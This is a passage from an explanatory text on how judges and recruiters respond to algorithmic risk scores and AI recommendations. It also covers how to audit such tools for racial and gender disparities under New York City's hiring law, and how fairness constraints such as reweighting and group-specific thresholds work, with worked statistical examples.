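| County 2 | 300 | 300 | 40% |
| Lenient decisions in both counties | 660 of 1,200 (55%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | |

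Most of the racial difference in Kentucky seems to have arisen this way. When Albright accounted for how each judge responded to the law, the 8-point difference between the effects on white and Black defendants fell to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher had a response to the recommendation that was about 4 points smaller. Fewer than 5 percent of defendants were Black in over half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30 percent were in a handful of others.

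A judge in the second county who carefully checked their own decisions for racial bias would find none. Someone would have to compare the counties to see where the gap came from.

The reason judges with more Black defendants responded less is uncertain. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect less political protection from a lenient recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime, but the study did not measure what judges expected. The pattern barely weakened when Albright accounted for the judges' race, sex and experience, whether they had faced a contested election, and how often defendants they released had got into trouble. Also accounting for the county's population and whether it was rural made the estimate smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so judges in larger places may simply have been harder to influence.

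### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when they sentence people for felonies, and low scores come with a recommendation of leniency. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

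Judges were more likely to follow the lenient recommendations for white defendants, according to another abstract of the study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, add that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted departures from the tool's advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while being Black was associated with longer ones.

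This did not necessarily make Virginia's courts more unequal. Bacon's Rebellion, a Virginia blog, reports that Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities increased statewide, although the result differed among the judges most likely to use the scores. Judges who were already harsher on Black defendants could have followed the tool unequally without widening the gap.

It is also harder to call an override a mistake in sentencing than in bail. A bail judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime, while a sentencing judge may also weigh punishment and deterrence. Stevenson and Doleac infer from the pattern of departures that the judges they studied had objectives besides reducing risk. Those objectives could justify leniency towards a defendant with a steady job. They are a poor reason to follow the same recommendation less often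 when the defendant is Black, though some of the difference might reflect facts about the cases that the data do not record.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which Virginia's judges always follow the tool. Sentences become shorter and fewer people go to prison, while reoffending rises slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges imprisoned the more dangerous ones.

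### The few judges who improved on the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how good judges' overrides were, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain one.

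A judge may override a tool because they prefer leniency or because they disagree with it about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers held each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, the researchers compared misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct that would have followed from releasing the 80 percent with the tool's lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again.

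Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given score. The researchers used those judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

They estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released. This suggests that the judges detained people who were less risky than those they released, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

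The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and did not differ noticeably from them in experience, sex, race or political party. Police work was the only background that mattered, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Both groups of judges used the facts in the algorithm, such as previous arrests, in much the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, which were weak indicators of risk. They were more willing than the better judges to release people accused of violence against an adult, which did indicate risk. They also set money bail more often (by 9.9 points), while the better judges more often required supervision (by 12.8 points) or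 set conditions about drugs and alcohol (by 9.3 points).

Another test measured how judges' release rates changed after they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The weaker judges' rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, although the next defendants had nothing to do with that crime and usually a different judge had released the person. The better judges' rates hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points. Overrides of this kind could widen a racial gap without any change in the tool or in the people arrested.

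Among white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm would have produced. These tended to be the more accurate judges. In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the more accurate judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

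The measurements show which information each group relied on, but nobody has tested whether teaching the weaker judges to use it differently would help. A court would also struggle to identify its best judges. Judges' performance in the first half of the data predicted their performance in the second (correlation 0.64), but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to evaluate them by. The accuracy measure also counts arrests, which can be as biased as reports to a child protection hotline, so a judge who adjusts for that bias could look inaccurate.

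### A randomised trial of pretrial scores

Imai and colleagues ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the first randomised field trial of risk scores for judges. It covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on nine facts about the defendant and the case. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Their decisions were no better or worse than those of judges without it on false positives or false negatives for reoffending, either overall or within each race and sex.

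Random assignment makes this trial stronger causal evidence than the before-and-after comparison in Kentucky, but the trial was small for detecting differences between groups. Its main outcomes occurred in about 30 percent of cases. At that rate, a comparison between two halves of the 1,891 people has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The margin is about 9 points for a group that makes up a fifth of the cases, so the trial could have missed a racial difference as large as Kentucky's.

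The trial also suggests that overrides do not perform poorly everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues compared decisions that judges made without the score to the PSA's own recommendations. The PSA misclassified more people than the judges did and was needlessly harsh about cash bail. A different algorithm, built from local data, beat most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, so the value of an override depends on the tool as well as the judge.

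### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI tool has first offered them a list of 100 candidates. They can choose people from the list, search for others themselves, or skip the list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025.

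The recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos, dates of birth or gender. Kaya and Bogers worked out candidates' gender from earlier records and first names, then calculated the ratio of women's selection rate to men's. The last column of the table shows how many of 100 selected candidates would be women at each ratio if the database held equal numbers of women and men.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's | Women per 100 selected |
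|---|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.70 | 41 |
| Recruiters contacting people from the AI's list | 0.79 | 44 |
| Recruiters searching by hand, having skipped the list | 0.81 | 45 |
| List and hand search combined | 0.85 | 46 |

The first row shows what would have happened if the AI had contacted its highest-ranked candidates itself, as many per job as the recruiters did. In the jobs where recruiters used the list, its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 and the recruiters' own choices from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters closed a little over a quarter of the gap to equality, case by case and without seeing anyone's gender. Doctors choosing patients for care management achieved only about a tenth of what was possible.

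Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted more diverse shortlists, consciously or not. The AI may equally have undervalued some good CVs that happened to belong to women, and recruiters may simply have recognised good candidates. The data do not show which explanation is correct. Recruiters' choices became more balanced at each step from viewing a CV to opening it to contacting the candidate. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer attention, but they did not vary how much attention recruiters gave.

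When recruiters looked at the AI's list first, the people they then found by hand had a ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.81 when they skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that seeing the recommendations made the later searches fairer.

That conclusion is doubtful, because recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. Which jobs they chose matters a great deal, since the ratio for contacted candidates was 0.59 among electricians and 2.43 among medical secretaries. The AI's top recommendations averaged 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.70 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. Women therefore seem to have done somewhat better in the combined group's jobs before any recruiter became involved, which could explain much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

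The ratios also compare women with men across the whole database, whatever their occupations. If many of the vacancies were for electricians and carpenters, a fair recruiter would contact fewer women than men. The mix of jobs probably does not explain the whole difference, because men were favoured within 85 percent of the 87 job categories. Including more women did not seem to make the matches worse, since candidates were very slightly more likely to respond positively when a shortlist contained more women.

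Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data. That is a reason to want an outside replication, although the paper reports that the company's AI was less balanced than its recruiters.

### Differences between the courts and the job portal

The next table compares the conditions in which these reviewers worked.

| | Kentucky judges | Judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Danish recruiters |
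|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the tool's advice | Charges and the police account, by phone | Detailed charges, address, warnings from court staff | Full CVs and their own searches |
| Race or gender | Names and forms could reveal race | Stated in the report | Hidden |
| Time | A few minutes per case | Hearings under five minutes, usually with the decision already made | An average of 106 CVs viewed per job |
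| What they learn afterwards | Misconduct by people they release | Misconduct by people released | Replies from people they contact, rarely who is hired |

Jobindex hid names and photos from recruiters for every job throughout the study, so there is no comparison to show whether this explains the recruiters' better results. The AI was still unbalanced with them hidden. Kaya and Bogers suspect that it learned from choices recruiters had made when they could still see names and photos, but they did not test this. The time recruiters had for each job may also help explain their results. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time per job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratios varied from month to month, but they did not measure workloads.

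Mistakes also have different consequences for judges and recruiters. McKay points out that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant commits a crime, because nobody learns that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who doubts the tool therefore has a reason to override it with a harsher decision. A recruiter contacts about 23 people per job, and most never reply, so including one unsuitable candidate does little harm.

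There is some evidence that blame matters to judges. Albright found that the recommendation made Kentucky's judges more lenient even towards people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. The judges hardly needed a tool to see that the risk was low, so the recommendation must have done more than inform them. Albright's explanation is that it let them share the blame with the legislature. This fits the result, but the judges might also have felt that they ought to respect the law. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests the effect of blame more directly. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny changed which recommendations the judges overrode without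 making their decisions more accurate.

The individual reviewer also mattered more in Kentucky than at Jobindex. In Kentucky, differences between judges accounted for most of the racial difference in who benefited. At Jobindex, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7 percent of the variation in gender balance from job to job, perhaps because everyone used the same search system. Training particular recruiters would therefore do little there, while in Kentucky it would matter a good deal which judges changed their habits.

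## Auditing results across groups

Albright had to compare many judges' decisions to trace Kentucky's racial gap to differences between them. An *audit* similarly examines many cases, comparing a tool's outputs or the final decisions by group. It doesn't depend on anyone spotting an error in a single file, and an auditor who pools 50 reviewers' cases can learn in days what would take one reviewer months. But an audit can reveal only what its figures measure, and the institution still has to act on them.

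### Choosing the people, groups and measures

An auditor starts by defining the decision and who was eligible for it. With the video-interview tool, the decision could be the tool's recommendation, the manager's invitation or the job offer, and each has a different pool of candidates. If the employer counts only applicants who completed the video, the figures exclude everyone who gave up because the software kept rejecting their recordings.

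The auditor then needs to know which group each person belongs to. An employer can ask applicants and keep the answers from the managers who decide, but many employers never ask. Jobindex, the Danish job portal, stopped asking for gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not consider it, which also removed information that an audit needs. Kaya and Bogers instead inferred gender from first names. Using data from about 600,000 people who had stated their gender, they assigned each name the gender most common among people with that name. In tests, this method labelled 94.5 percent of people, nearly always correctly.

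Names are an unreliable guide to race, so an audit that infers race from names will mislabel some people. These errors usually make a gap between groups look smaller. If two equally large groups have selection rates of 60 and 40 percent, and a tenth of each group is mislabeled at random, the measured rates will be 58 and 42 percent, and the 20-point gap will look like 16 points.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Selection rates are easy to calculate because the auditor doesn't need to know who should have been selected. But they would not have revealed the bias in the care-management score, which selected Black patients more often than others and still underestimated how ill they were. A ratio of selection rates can also hide a large difference in refusals when almost everyone gets a favourable decision. If a benefits agency approves 98 percent of group A and 95 percent of group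 B, the ratio is 0.97, but people in group B are two and a half times as likely to be refused.

It is best to choose the measures before seeing any results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering figures.

### Measuring a gap and its uncertainty

The usual American benchmark is the *four-fifths rule*. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb".

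Suppose an employer selects 48 of 80 applicants from group A and 12 of 30 from group B. The rates are 60 and 40 percent, so the selection rate ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the rates is:

(0.60 − 0.40) ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 80 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 30) = 0.20 ± 0.206

The interval runs from −0.6 to 40.6 percentage points and just includes zero, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. If the employer had selected three more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.83, which passes. The table shows the results for ten times as many applicants at the same rates.

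| | 110 applicants | 1,100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 48 of 80 | 480 of 800 |
| Selected from group B | 12 of 30 | 120 of 300 |
| Selection rate ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.6 to 40.6 points | 13.5 to 26.5 points |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.42 to 1.07 | 0.57 to 0.77 |

With 1,100 applicants, the gap is clear, and even the top of the interval for the ratio is below 0.80. The smaller sample doesn't rule out discrimination, since it is also compatible with a gap of 40 points. It is a reason to look more closely and collect more data.

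In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 50 percent of 100,000 people in one group and 49 percent of 100,000 in another, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but the second group's selection rate is still 98 percent of the first's. An auditor therefore needs to report both the size of a gap and how certain it is.

### Tool outputs, final decisions and overrides

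The figures above describe final decisions, which combine the tool's recommendations with the managers' overrides. An audit needs to measure all three separately. Here is one way the 1,100 decisions could have come about.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recommends | 440 of 800 (55%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.91 |
| Managers reject people the tool recommends | 20 of 440 (5%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | |
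| Managers select people the tool does not recommend | 60 of 360 (17%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | |
| Final selections | 480 of 800 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.67 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule, and the managers' overrides account for 15 of the 20 points in the final gap. An auditor who checked only the tool would have approved it. If the employer had checked only the final decisions, it might have replaced the tool and left most of the gap in place.

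A tool's bias can also go unnoticed when final decisions look fair overall. If Allegheny County looked only at those decisions, it would not know how much it depended on its hotline workers to narrow the tool's racial gap, and the gap in final decisions could widen if new staff followed the score more closely.

Separating these figures requires an *override log*. For every case, including those where the reviewer agreed with the tool, the log should record the output as the reviewer saw it, the tool's version, the decision, the reviewer's identity and the reason for any override. The institution can store group membership separately and let only the auditor link it to the log.

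Breaking down the results by reviewer helps show whether a problem is limited to one person or shared. If one manager made 30 of the 45 rejections of recommended group B applicants, the employer should look at that manager's files. If ten managers made four or five each, the cause is more likely something they share, such as the interview guidelines. Figures for one reviewer are often imprecise, as they were for individual bail judges, so they are better for choosing which files to reread than for disciplining anyone.

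The log shows how often managers override the tool, but not whether they were right to. To find out, the employer could ask a second manager to assess a random sample of overridden cases without seeing the score or the first decision.

### Finding the cause and acting on it

Once a gap is clear, the auditor looks for its source. To test whether the transcription software is the cause, an employer could have people transcribe a sample of recordings by hand, run those transcripts through the scoring model and compare the groups' scores. If the gap closes, the software's transcripts caused it. If it remains, the auditor can look at the scoring model, the cutoff or the jobs each group applied for.

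Stanford University (2026) reports that researchers found racial bias in AI hiring tools but could not yet explain it. An employer that cannot explain bias in its tool can still stop using it for the affected jobs while it investigates.

The institution should also consider remedies for people the tool has already harmed. The American transplant network restored waiting time to Black kidney patients, and an employer could reopen recent rejections. The audit must then be repeated, because software updates and changes in who applies can alter the results. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model developed new biases in live use after its builders had reduced the ones they knew about.

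### New York City's audit law

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law took effect in July 2023. According to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

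An independent auditor must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, then divide each by the rate of the most selected group to get the law's "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose scores in both groups centre on 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 8 in group B. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score above 65, it selects 6.7 percent of group A and 3.0 percent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.45.

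DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law also applies only when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose managers treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that it needs no audit. Human review then replaces auditing, even though reviewers who are free to ignore a tool can still reproduce its bias.

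Few employers published anything at first. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They could not tell which of the others had broken the law, because an employer without an audit may have no AI hiring tool or may have decided its tool falls outside the law's definition. Some employers may also have withheld unfavourable audits. The researchers suggest that company lawyers may see breaking the law as less risky than publishing figures that rejected applicants could use in a lawsuit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

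After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. An earlier study of 13 reports had found that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.80, but the two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. In 62 percent of the audits, the researchers could not tell which job the employer used the tool for. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

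In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

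Enforcement looks more likely in late 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes Levine's AI strategy, which emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department will have to divide its attention between hiring tools and other issues, including personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

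### A hiring tool that looked fair on average

Better enforcement will not help much if audits hide bias by averaging it out. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers and types of job, and this pooling made one widely used hiring tool look fair.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All used pymetrics, a company that asks applicants to play online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then recommended the applicants whose results looked more like the employees'.

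Among applicants who reported their race, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. These figures pass the four-fifths rule easily. The researchers then examined each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall selection rate ratio, compared with White applicants | 0.90 | 0.91 |
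| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had the highest group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose a tool recommends 60 percent of group A for both kinds of job, but 80 percent of group B for warehouse jobs and 40 percent for finance jobs. If equal numbers apply for each kind of job, both groups have an overall rate of 60 percent, and the combined figures don't show that group B's rate in finance is only 0.67 times group A's.

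To count a position as having adverse impact, Bommasani and colleagues required a ratio below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap, with z of at least 1.96:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, A is the group with the highest rate, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the employer with 110 applicants, z is 1.88, just below the significance threshold. With 1,100 applicants, it is 5.9. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some large gaps by chance, so the researchers also applied a stricter correction, which reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82.

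The hiring managers at these companies were poorly placed to correct this. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the tool did not recommend about 42 percent of applicants, or roughly 1,000 per position. Bommasani and colleagues treat those applicants as rejected, because employers could not feasibly read every application. The data do not include final decisions, so managers may have advanced some of them anyway. Earlier research on smaller applicant pools found that employers shortlisted 18 to 31 percent of applicants ranked in the bottom half. But however many applicants managers advanced, the tool's recommendations remained just as unequal.

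The researchers also found that 4 percent of the people who applied to ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, a larger share than independent decisions would produce. No employer could have seen this in its own data, because discovering that the same people kept being turned away requires records from many employers.

### Missing data and small groups

About 60 percent of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Missing data are also common in New York's audits, 83 percent of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to one group. If the group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between:

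s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the example with 110 applicants, suppose another 20 people did not state their group. If all 20 belonged to group B, its rate could be anywhere from 24 percent (12/50) to 64 percent (32/50). If group A's rate stays at 60 percent, the ratio could be as low as 0.40 or as high as 1.07. In the New York audits that gave the necessary figures, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28 percent under the more realistic assumption that people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, which still leaves a good deal of doubt.

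Small groups are also hard to audit. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so the audits often omit Native American or Pacific Islander applicants. Adding people from other groups barely reduces the margin of error. If the employer with 110 applicants had 800 from group A instead of 80, but still only 30 from group B, the margin would fall only from 21 points to 18.

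Pooling data from several years or employers gives larger samples, but it can hide the kind of bias that Bommasani and colleagues found. An auditor can reduce this risk by pooling only similar jobs that use the same version of the tool. If a group is still too small, the auditor may learn more from carefully rereading its members' files than from a ratio, though this has the same limits as judging one case at a time.

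### Who pays for the audit

Employers and vendors usually choose and pay the auditor, who then has a reason not to disappoint them. One New York audit used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores. Another auditor declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, sometimes when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

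A paid audit can also be honest but too narrow. In a study that pymetrics funded, researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues later examined data from real applicants and found adverse impact in many positions. Seven models are a small sample, and a model that satisfies that constraint in training may not satisfy it once different people apply.

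Pymetrics deserves some credit for supplying the later study's data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research. Few vendors allow this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. This would make weak audits easier to find, although auditors would still not be independent of their clients.

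### Harm before the figures arrive

If the employer in the example receives 110 applications a month, it needs ten months to collect the 1,100 that make the gap clear. By then it has selected 120 people from group B instead of the 180 it would have selected at group A's rate. The delay can be much longer. The pymetrics data end in 2022, but the study appeared in 2026, when a correction could no longer help most of the applicants.

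Testing the tool on past applications can catch some problems before anyone uses it. Once the tool is in use, the employer could check the figures every month, though frequent checks produce more false alarms. A suspicious early figure should therefore prompt a small, reversible step, such as having managers read a sample of the applications that the tool rejected. This is a good use of reviewers because they can use the group figures to decide where to look.

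### How reviewers' reports can help

Reviewers can also tell an auditor what to look for. Suppose five hiring managers each report a transcript in which the software dropped a technical word, and all five applicants had the same accent. None of the managers can tell whether the software generally makes more errors with that accent, but the auditor now knows to test for it.

Averaging over many files can reveal the 4-point accent fault that was almost impossible to see in a single file. If managers record their own rating before they see the score, the auditor can compare the average difference between score and rating for 200 applicants with the accent and 200 without it. With a standard deviation of 10 points again, the standard error of that comparison is √(10²/200 + 10²/200) = 1 point, so a 4-point fault is easy to detect.

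The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a bias is, because managers may report the biases they expect and overlook others. For instance, Allegheny's hotline workers and the county disagreed about how the tool treated families that had used public services. An auditor could settle much of that disagreement by comparing the scores with what later happened to similar families, and then tell the workers which of their suspicions were right.

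## Building fairness limits into the model

When an audit finds a disparity, the institution can try to fix the tool instead of asking reviewers to work around it. A *fairness constraint* limits how large a measured disparity can be when developers train a model or set its thresholds. Developers can change the data before training, penalise the disparity during training, or adjust the thresholds afterwards. The correction then applies to every case, including those where a reviewer would see nothing wrong.

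Deleting the protected characteristic from the data is often not enough, because other facts in the file can reveal it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained models on US census records to predict who had a high income. The models predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 16.5 percentage points when the data included sex and by 16.7 points when sex was removed. With Dutch census data on occupations, deleting sex roughly halved the gap, to 17.9 points.

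### Reweighting the training data

Kamiran and Calders propose giving each training example a weight:

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

Here s is the person's group and c is the recorded outcome. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In their example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and employers accept four of the men and two of the women. Accepted women make up 20 percent of the data. If sex made no difference, they would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

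| | Applicants | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Women accepted | 2 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, the acceptance rate is 60 percent for both sexes. During training, a mistake about an accepted woman counts twice as much as one about an accepted man.

Balancing the data doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions will be balanced too. It also treats the whole difference in acceptance rates as bias, even if some of it came from differences in qualifications.

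### Penalising the gap during training

A developer can instead put the limit on the predictions themselves. To limit the gap in false negative rates (FNR), for example, the training problem becomes:

minimise err(h) subject to |FNR_B(h) − FNR_A(h)| ≤ ε

Here h is the model, err(h) is the share of all its predictions that are wrong, and ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solve problems of this kind by adding a penalty for breaking the limit. (Their version compares each group with the overall rate.) If group B has the higher false negative rate, the quantity to minimise is:

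err(h) + λ × (FNR_B(h) − FNR_A(h) − ε)

The invented hiring tool is wrong about 75 of 300 applicants, or 25 percent, and its false negative rates differ by 30 points. Suppose a second model is wrong about 27 percent of applicants but has a gap of 5 points, and the developer sets ε at 0.05. With λ at 0.05, the first model's total is 0.25 + 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.2625, which is lower than the second model's 0.27. With λ at 0.10, the first model's total rises to 0.275, so the second model has the lower total.

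To find the right penalty, Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty if the gap is too wide, and trains again. The final product is a mixture of these models, and the software picks one at random for each decision. Two identical applicants could therefore get different results, which would be hard to explain to the one who was rejected. A developer can use a single model instead, but may have to accept more errors or a slightly wider gap.

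The researchers compared their constrained training method with reweighting and group thresholds on four data sets about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Almost every method greatly reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch occupation data. Reweighting often left a substantial gap, while constrained training generally did as well as the alternatives or better. But the test cases were a random quarter of the same data, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would perform on a different population.

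### Setting a threshold for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained model alone and choose a separate cutoff for each group. With R as the score and t_g as the cutoff for group g, the rule is:

recommend if R > t_g

Suppose the invented hiring tool recommends people who score 60 or above and gives the suited and unsuited applicants in group B these scores.

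| Score | Suited | Unsuited |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or above | 25 | 10 |
| 56 to 59 | 15 | 8 |
| Below 56 | 10 | 32 |

If the employer lowers the cutoff for group B to 56, the tool recommends 40 of group B's 50 suited applicants. The group's false negative rate falls from 50 to 20 percent, the same as group A's. The tool also recommends 8 more of the group's unsuited applicants, which raises its false positive rate from 20 to 36 percent. Total errors across both groups fall from 75 to 68.

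Inviting group B's rejected applicants at random would have brought in about 24 unsuited people. The lower cutoff brings in far fewer, because the score still helps to distinguish between applicants within the group. But a group B applicant who scores 57 now gets a recommendation, while a group A applicant with the same score does not.

Hardt and colleagues use the term *equal opportunity* for equal treatment of the people who deserve the favourable outcome. A stricter standard, *equalised odds*, requires both error rates to match across groups. The new cutoff satisfies equal opportunity but not equalised odds.

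### Why no model can satisfy every measure

An institution might want a flag to be equally reliable for both groups and also want equal error rates. This is usually impossible when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an equation that holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

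FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV is the *precision*, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

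Suppose a fraud model has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate of fraud is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
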